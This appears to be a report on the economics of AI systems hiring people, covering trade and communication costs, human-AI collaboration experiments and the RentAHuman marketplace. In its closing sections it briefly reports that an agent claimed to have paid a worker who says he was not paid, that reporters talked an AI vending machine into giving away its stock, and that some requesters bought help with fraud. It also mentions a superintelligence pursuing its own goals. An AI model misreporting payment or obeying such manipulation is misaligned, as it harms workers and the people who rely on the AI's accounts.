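Each cost multiplies the price, so an item that leaves the factory at $100 costs the buyer about $270. Without the language barrier, it would cost about $252. The language barrier therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the $170 that trade costs add.

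The share is uncertain, partly because it depends on σ. If σ is 5 instead of 8, the same effect on trade corresponds to a tax of about 12%. If σ is 8 and d takes the larger value of 1, the tax is 15%. Even at 15%, a common language would leave most of the cost in place.

Language is probably a larger share of the cost when people sell work over the internet, since there is no freight or shop to pay for. The eBay study supports this a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that removing the administrative and logistical costs of exporting raised eBay's export revenue by 12.3%, about as much as the better translator did. An AI that hired people online would avoid many of the costs in the table, but it would have others not listed there, such as the cost of checking the quality of the work.

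### The speed of speech

Telling someone what to do takes time, even in a shared language. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, had 170 people read texts aloud in 17 languages. They measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Spanish and Japanese speakers produce many syllables per second, but each syllable carries less information because it is easier to predict from the one before. Vietnamese and Thai speakers produce fewer syllables per second, but each carries more information. These differences largely cancel out, with an average across languages of about 39 bits per second, so an AI couldn't save much time by choosing a different human language.

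Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a lower figure of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because a reader can guess most of the text from what came before. By the same method, speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues get a higher number mainly because they considered only how well one syllable predicts the next, while a listener can predict from the whole conversation.

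A 500-word instruction takes a little over three minutes to say at 160 words a minute, and most adults could read it in about two. A current AI model writes perhaps 75 words per second, so it could produce the instruction in about 7 seconds, not counting time spent thinking first.

The AI can therefore write the instruction and do other work while the person reads. In Smith's example, hiring the doctor for $80 left the AI 3.6 minutes for overhead. Writing 500 words would take about 3% of that time, and saying them aloud would take almost 90% if the AI could do nothing else while speaking.

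The person's reading time also costs money. At $80 an hour, two minutes of reading costs less than $3, which hardly matters for an hour's work. But if the job requires a 100,000-word manual, the AI writes it in 22 minutes and the person needs about seven hours to read it, which costs $560. That is far too much for a single appointment worth $200, so the manual, like the doctor's training, makes sense only if its cost is spread over many appointments.

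## Experiments on people and AI working together

An AI can explain a job in perfect Polish and still get back a worse answer than it would have reached alone. Easy communication is therefore not enough, because the human's contribution also has to improve the result. Researchers have tested many times whether it does, usually by comparing a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task.

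### The pair against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. For each comparison, they subtracted the better of the person's and the AI's solo scores from the pair's score. They then divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, to average results from different kinds of test.

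| Comparisons included | Pair minus the better of the two, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creative tasks, such as writing text or making images | +0.19 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a person and an AI working together would on average score 2.3 points below the better of the two working alone, but 6.4 points above the person alone. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the pairs did clearly better on creative tasks than on decisions.

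Two of the pooled results come from experiments with the same design. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When they identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was again right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule it.

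A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, but an AI employer could keep that decision for itself. If it used a person's answer only when that answer was more likely to be right than its own, it would lose at most the overhead of consulting the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational decision-maker who combines what the person and the AI know never does worse than either would alone, and does better whenever the person has evidence that the AI lacks. The average losses therefore reflect how people use an AI's advice more than what an AI could gain from people.

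### When the AI decides what to pass on

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared people who could pass work to an AI with an AI that could pass work to people. Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), gives the details. The task was to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten categories for each. The AI was a Google image classifier, and the 449 participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

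The classifier gave each of its answers a score, used to estimate the chance that the answer was right. It kept an image if this estimate was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed the image to a person.

| Who sorts the images | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can pass images to people | 87.0% |

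The AI gained ten percentage points from partners who were worse than it was on average. It did better with a partner than alone in all but three of 146 pairings. People who could pass images to the AI did worse than if they had passed it every image.

This seems to have happened because the AI could identify the images it was likely to get wrong, and people could not. Among easy images, people asked for the AI's answer more often on the harder ones, as they should. But among images that fewer than 70% of people got right, how often they asked was unrelated to difficulty.

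A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people lacked a good rule for passing images to the AI or didn't want to use it. Advising them to pass on every image they weren't certain about raised the share they passed on from 13% to 34%, but raised accuracy only from 74.8% to 76.7%. When the software enforced the rule, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. People were willing to hand over work, but they chose the wrong images, and even when they reported the highest level of certainty, they were wrong about 13% of the time.

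The AI could still choose well which images to give to people when its own accuracy fell sharply. On blurred images, the AI was 54% accurate and people were 48% accurate. Giving people the images for which the AI's confidence was lowest could raise accuracy to about 63%.

However, nobody received images from the AI. The participants sorted all 100, and the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had used only some of their answers. A person given only the difficult images might become tired or careless, or might concentrate harder because the work was more interesting.

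### What ten more correct images cost

The sessions took 57.7 minutes on average, including the instructions, or about 35 seconds per image. If the AI hands 30 of the 100 images to the person, the person needs about 17 minutes, and the pair gets 87 images right instead of 77. Each additional correct image takes 1.7 minutes of human time.

Participants earned an average of $4.45 for the 100 images, so labeling 30 images would cost about $1.34, or 13 cents for each additional correct label. The AI has almost no overhead because it sends a picture, receives one of ten labels and doesn't check the answer. Hiring the person is worthwhile if correcting a wrong label is worth more than 13 cents and no better classifier can do it for less.

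Tasks based on photographs are easier to pass on than most because a photograph needs no explanation or background. Checking facts takes longer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants (an average of 471 per experiment) each made about 13 judgements an hour, or one every 4.6 minutes, so getting three votes on a claim would take about 14 minutes of human time. Using human votes where the AI was unsure raised accuracy to 90.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone.

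The AI could also help the fact-checkers, for example by finding evidence for them. This help was useful in an earlier round but brought no measurable benefit once the fact-checkers had improved. An AI employer would have to keep testing whether its help was still worth the time it took.

### Smaller gains with a newer model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. They assembled 1,886 questions, including science problems, questions about long documents and tests of whether someone was being deceptive, and collected answers from more than 420 people. The table compares the results on 952 test questions with those for the photographs.

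| | Photographs | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| People alone | 71.7% | 49.9% |
| Combination, based on confidence | 87.0% | 69.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two answers | 89.9% | 77.8% |

The combination of people and GPT-5-mini got only about four more questions right than GPT-5-mini alone, which is too few to rule out chance. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when only one of them had it would have added 8.9 percentage points. The combination gained only 0.4 of those points, whereas combining people with the image classifier gained ten of a possible 12.9. GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to when it needed people's help, and on the deception tests it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

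Those four extra correct answers also took a lot of human work. The combination used human answers for between 1% and 7% of the questions. At 7%, with three people voting on each question, it took 200 human answers to get four more correct results. The rules that worked best also compared the AI's confidence with the people's, so people had to answer before it was clear whether their answers were worth using.

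In another version, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller parts, nine on average, and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the AI had been least confident, this raised human accuracy by 25 percentage points for long documents but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science. It did not improve results on the deception tests. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI asked people about the advice but not whether the adviser was behaving suspiciously. The AI and the people shared a language, and clearer wording would not have helped, because the AI had left out the question that mattered.

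The participants were not experts, and specialists would probably have done better on the science questions. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a more encouraging result from a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several people's diagnoses with those of AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes. An AI employer would have to decide whether a few more correct diagnoses justify paying several professionals to read the same case.

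### When people stay in charge

Experiments in which people make the final decision have not become more favourable to human-AI pairs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their review for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the review covered 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces this gap to 0.20.

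The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is consistent with the case for specialisation, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Some of the clearest examples of people with AI doing worse than AI alone come from medicine. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings by clinicians in six settings. In all six, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors had a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

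A programming test that Khosravi and Huo also examined had the opposite result. The AI agent solved 0.67% of the problems alone, people alone solved 18.89%, and together they solved 31.11%. The designers built the test to require collaboration, so it shows that some tasks benefit from collaboration, but not how common those tasks are. The result also fits the older pattern in which the pair gains when the person is the stronger partner.

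In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, with help from one of 13 language models or none. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by about 8%. The models' own work improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, but people's work was no better with stronger models than with weaker ones, apparently because people stopped once the result was good enough.

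A better AI can make a human-AI pair less accurate. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* models people who may count the same clue twice, once when they notice it themselves and again when the AI's advice reflects it. They may also trust the advice too much or too little. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4o did better alone than with a human partner, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8b was close to the point where a human partner starts to help.

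### Knowing when to ask

An AI employer needs to know when a person's answer is worth the cost of asking. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested this with seven language models and 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned one point, and a model could consult an expert for a fee and a charge for waiting. It should ask only if

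expert's accuracy − cost of asking > model's own chance of being right

If the expert is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, asking the expert raises the average score by at most 0.1 points. This is the break-even overhead, measured in points instead of time.

The models took little account of the penalty for waiting. When it was 1.5 points, asking the expert always lost points, because even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5, while a wrong answer of its own scored zero. They still asked on 21% to 94% of trials, depending on the model. Four of the seven asked more often with a penalty of 0.1 points than with none.

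The models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when they had to work out the scores from the accuracies and costs, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time. In a separate test, a fixed rule that made this choice for them earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question. So the mistake seems easy to fix with ordinary software, and it would be surprising if a superintelligence made it. The waiting was only a number in the instructions, so the test did not measure how long a real person would take.

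Other AI systems don't ask for help often enough. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), agents worked in a program for writing code. When a person could take over, one model's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 6.7% to 66.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 45 to 12.5. When the agents had to request help themselves, they rarely did, and gained little. The benchmark records how long the person operates the software, but someone who may need to take over also has to spend time watching.

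Some questions are worth asking because only the person knows the answer. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to move a customer to the cheapest economy flights. Without asking, the agent kept the customer's business-class seat. When it checked the details and asked for approval, it booked correctly. When the human led the work, the booking was also correct but took 50% more conversational turns. Across the benchmark, working with humans as equal partners let agents complete up to 65% of the tasks they had failed alone, but more human control sometimes made results worse.

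This kind of help doesn't depend on the person being good at the job, so it could remain useful however capable the agent becomes. But it is useful because the agent is trying to give a human customer what they want, and a superintelligence pursuing its own goals would have no customer to ask.

### If the AI's time has a price

Most of these experiments use tasks that a person or an AI can attempt alone at a screen, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare. That leaves out much of the physical work that an AI without enough robots might most want to hire people to do. The researchers could also grade the tasks they chose, because they knew the right answers or had experts to judge the work. An AI employer would often have to pay for that checking.

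The experiments also assign no value to the AI's time, apart from the points in the test by You and colleagues. They compare results on a single task and do not account for what else the AI could have done. A person who makes the AI's work worse may still be valuable if they do a different job and free the AI for something else.

Suppose a person and an AI have 200 photographs to sort, and each has time for only 100. They should split the pile. The AI would get 77 right and the person about 72, for a total of 149. If they worked together on the same 100, they would get only 87 right and leave the other 100 unsorted.

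If the AI has time for all 200 images, it gets 154 right alone. If it passes its doubtful images to the person, together they could get about 174 right, as long as no more than half the images are doubtful. The person therefore adds about 20 correct images when the AI has enough time, compared with 72 when its time is scarce.

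## Markets where AI agents hire people

Those experiments leave out most physical work, which is the main thing sold on RentAHuman. This online marketplace opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for jobs such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. Its agents are far from superintelligent, and they work for people or companies. But software on the site can find and instruct workers, check their work and pay them, so we can see which of these steps go wrong.

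### From request to payment

A developer first connects an agent to the site, either through an ordinary programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI models to outside services. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes what happens next:

1. The agent searches people's profiles by location, skills and hourly rate.
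2. It messages one person directly, or posts a task and chooses among the people who apply.
3. It puts the payment into escrow, which means that the site holds the money while the worker does the job.
4. The worker uploads proof, usually a photograph stamped with the time or place.
5. The agent examines the proof and releases the money.

According to *Rentahuman*, API Evangelist's profile of its programming interface, the site also has controls on how much an agent can spend and accepts cards and a cryptocurrency.

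Escrow, described earlier as a way to enforce a deal, is a deposit held by a third party. It assures the worker that the money exists, but the agent still decides whether the proof is good enough.

People can use RentAHuman without an AI agent. Its page tells customers to choose someone nearby themselves "or let your AI agent make the match". So a listing on the site is not in itself evidence that an AI was trying to hire someone.

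### Sign-ups and finished jobs

In December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Creating one is free, so the number mostly reflects people's curiosity. In March, one of the founders told Becher that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, which is less than one for every hundred of the roughly 590,000 workers registered at the time.

Becher also counted 11,300 open tasks, which may be too high. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303, while the homepage showed 12,049. Those 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places for workers in total, because a single listing might be for 500 people to follow a social media account. The homepage figure was apparently the number of places, and Becher's may be too.

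Few of those places had a worker. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8%, though they also mention 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%. The status "completed" is weak evidence that anyone did the work, since 35 of the 37 completed listings showed no worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Escrow can't protect someone who does the job while applying for it, because there is no deal yet.

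Some press reports made the early evidence look firmer than it was. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, wrote that completion rates "remain low" and gave the example of a $40 job to collect a package from a San Francisco post office. That example comes from Futurism, which had reported only that this one task had 30 applicants and was still not done after two days. Landes also mentioned one "verified success story", a company head who earned money by checking some software keys, but Gizmodo had reported only that he claimed to have done this. The figure that 13% of users had connected a cryptocurrency wallet came from the co-founder of another business that helps people earn cryptocurrency.

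The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that WIRED's Reece Rogers looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. He asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job promoting a podcast and heard nothing. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. For a third job he took a taxi to collect some flyers, which weren't there. The agent needed almost no effort to write the ten messages, but Rogers had to read them, and they put him off.

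The typical listing in February had 29 applications, so agents had plenty of willing people to choose from, but the site lacked work that somebody was ready to pay for.

### Who posts the tasks

Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through the programming interface or MCP instead of the website. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to addresses that feed straight into software. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound on automated posting, because software can also operate the website through a browser. They also found that some requesters used the site to buy help with fraud and other abuse.

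People can also use the programming interface, so we don't know how many of the 99 tasks an AI decided to post. Artificial Studio (2026), summarising an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, says the story of autonomous agents hiring people was untrue. That seems too strong given how fast some accounts posted, but we shouldn't assume that every listing was an AI's decision.

### What workers have to prove

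There is more data on checking than on any other part of the transaction cost. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779. Two people independently recorded what each listing required, and a third resolved their disagreements.

Written confirmation was the most common form of proof, at 57.8%, and 30.9% of listings required proof of the worker's identity. The table shows some other requirements, with separate figures for requesters the platform labels as agents or bots and those it labels as human.

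| Requirement | All 779 listings | 72 labelled agent or bot | 676 labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 37.1% | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 2.8% | 11.7% |

YeckehZaare also counted listings that required at least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks. These made up 75.0% of the agent-labelled listings and 55.3% of the human-labelled ones. The difference mainly suggests that agents post more physical jobs, rather than that they monitor workers more closely. The share of agent-labelled listings that required physical action was also 75.0%, so including the other two requirements did not raise the agent figure.

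The higher rate of repeated checks in agent-labelled listings depends on a single requester name, so it is weaker evidence of close monitoring than it first appears. That name accounts for half of the 72 agent-labelled listings and for 25 of the 28 that involved repeated checks. Without it, the share involving repeated checks falls from 38.9% to 8.3%, compared with 16.6% for human-labelled listings.

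The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare chose the three-part comparison after seeing the data, so he presents it as a hypothesis. Nobody verified the labels. In February the site had labelled as human all 99 listings that arrived through software. If it was still doing this in May, some of the 676 listings labelled human came from agents.

The audit covers only what requesters asked for, so we don't know how many workers sent a photograph or whether anyone looked at it. More than half of the 779 listings were already cancelled. Sometimes the photograph was the job itself, so asking for it added no burden.

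Still, the requirements suggest that workers bear much of the burden of checking. A requester can ask for an identity document in one sentence, while the worker has to find it, photograph it and trust a stranger with it. Workers who mind this will want more pay, so requesters will probably bear part of the burden through higher prices.

### A lobster, a shop and a café

In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman used the site RentAHuman to hire a man in Mexico for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, reports that the agent chose him from about 70 candidates, with occasional help from its human handlers. It later scolded him for sending photographs when they had agreed on video. The agent could not view either, so its handlers watched the footage and told it that the moment of release was missing.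 The agent then wrote that it had released the money, but the worker wrote that he had spent two days on the job without being paid. The handlers suggested that the site might be at fault.

The agent had no trouble explaining the job or complaining about the result, but it needed people to do the checking. Escrow didn't prevent a dispute over payment.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, has put an agent in charge of a shop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them. It also made mistakes with the staff's schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

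Andon Labs legally employs Luna's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, so they don't have to rely on the AI's promises (Fortune, 2026). This removes most of the enforcement problem, but only because the AI is backed by a company that the workers could sue.

In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired one of its staff, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. The staff handbook had disappeared from the AI's working memory, according to *What Happens When AI is in Charge* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), which summarises a report in *Time*. Luna did warn the worker repeatedly before it recommended dismissal. But *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) says that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out,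 and that agents like Luna have difficulty acting unless someone prompts them.

Recording when someone arrives is easy, but Luna struggled to remember what it had agreed with its staff and apply it without a reminder. Better software could seemingly fix this, as it could the problem of the agent that promises to check back tomorrow and then isn't running, so it is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

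It is doubtful that the shop gains anything from its staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. An earlier project, an AI-run vending machine, went bankrupt after reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock.

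The company's café in Stockholm, run by another agent, Mona, apparently did better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks as a success, but that is a short time, and many of the customers may have come to see a café run by an AI.

### The cost of one photograph

Suppose a listing pays $25, the median price in the February study, for a photograph of a shop, so that an agent can tell whether the shop is still open. Of this, $23 is for the visit and $2 is for taking a second photograph that includes the street sign, as proof.

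RentAHuman takes a cut of each payment, but fees are clearer at two smaller markets, Human Pages and RentHuman. Human Pages lists fees of 5 cents to view a profile and 25 cents to make a job offer. According to Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, requesters on RentHuman pay a 20% fee on top of the worker's reward, and the worker is paid only if the requester approves the result.

The other numbers are invented. For each attempt, the agent views 20 profiles, makes one offer, and uses 20 cents of computing power to give instructions and check the photographs. One attempt in five fails. The agent notices, pays the worker nothing and tries again, so it needs 1.25 attempts on average. But 3% of the photographs it accepts show the wrong shop, and each mistake costs it $100.

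The agent could also have a person spend five minutes checking the photographs from each attempt. At $37 an hour, the average YeckehZaare paid for reading listings, this would cost $3.08 per attempt. Suppose the check reduces the share of mistakes to 1%.

| Average cost of one accepted photograph | The AI checks | A person checks too |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the shop | $23.00 | $23.00 |
| Proof | $2.00 | $2.00 |
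| Platform fee | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Profile views and job offers | $1.56 | $1.56 |
| The AI's computing power | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Person's checking time | None | $3.85 |
| Mistakes | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $34.81 | $36.66 |

The human check would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about $190, which it doesn't here. It probably is worthwhile for a photograph that the agent uses to decide whether to send a $10,000 delivery.

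The AI's own overhead is less than 1% of the total. If the photograph is worth $50 to the agent, the deal leaves a gain of about $15, so the computing power could cost 60 times as much before the deal failed the break-even formula. Human supervision is far more expensive. If someone had to watch the agent, as the lobster's handlers did, 25 minutes at $37 an hour would use up the gain.

The budget understates the agent's costs because it assumes that workers don't charge more to make up for unpaid trips. If one trip in five earns nothing, a worker who gets $25 for each of the others averages $20 per trip. To average $25, the worker has to charge $31.25, which adds $7.50 to the agent's costs once the fee is included. The deal would still go ahead, but the gain would be half as large.

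A photograph is also unusually easy to check. If the agent hired someone to find out whether the shop's owner seemed honest, it would have to rely on the worker's judgement, and more photographs wouldn't help much.

### Why today's agents need people

The most obvious thing agents lack is a body. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company's founders say that agents can write code and spend money but still can't pick up supplies or take photographs inside a shop. Andon Labs similarly says, in a blog post that blooloop quotes, that Luna hired people for its shop because it knew it needed them.

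Agents also lack accounts and identities of their own. In YeckehZaare's audit, 24.4% of listings required workers to use or verify an account on another service. A person may be no better than an AI at writing a post, but they have an account that other users and websites accept as human.

The law is another obstacle. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so someone else has to be the legal party to its contract with a worker, such as the developer, the account's owner or the platform. Nobody has settled which of them a worker should sue for unpaid wages. Andon Labs avoids the question by signing the leases and employing the shop's staff itself.

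These reasons hold even if people are expensive and hard to manage. The agent that wants a photograph of a shop cannot take one itself, so hiring someone makes sense as long as the photograph is worth more than the total cost, including overhead. If a robot could take the same photograph for $3, including instructions and checks, the agent would save more than $30 by not hiring anyone, even though people had become no harder to deal with.

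That alternative is not yet generally available. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to the end of August 2026 and concluded that AI-controlled robots and laboratories work within limits but have not proved reliable unattended in the open world. Some of the work done through RentAHuman may help change this. Its founders say they already use it to collect data for robotics companies, and one job they list is recording household chores to train robots.
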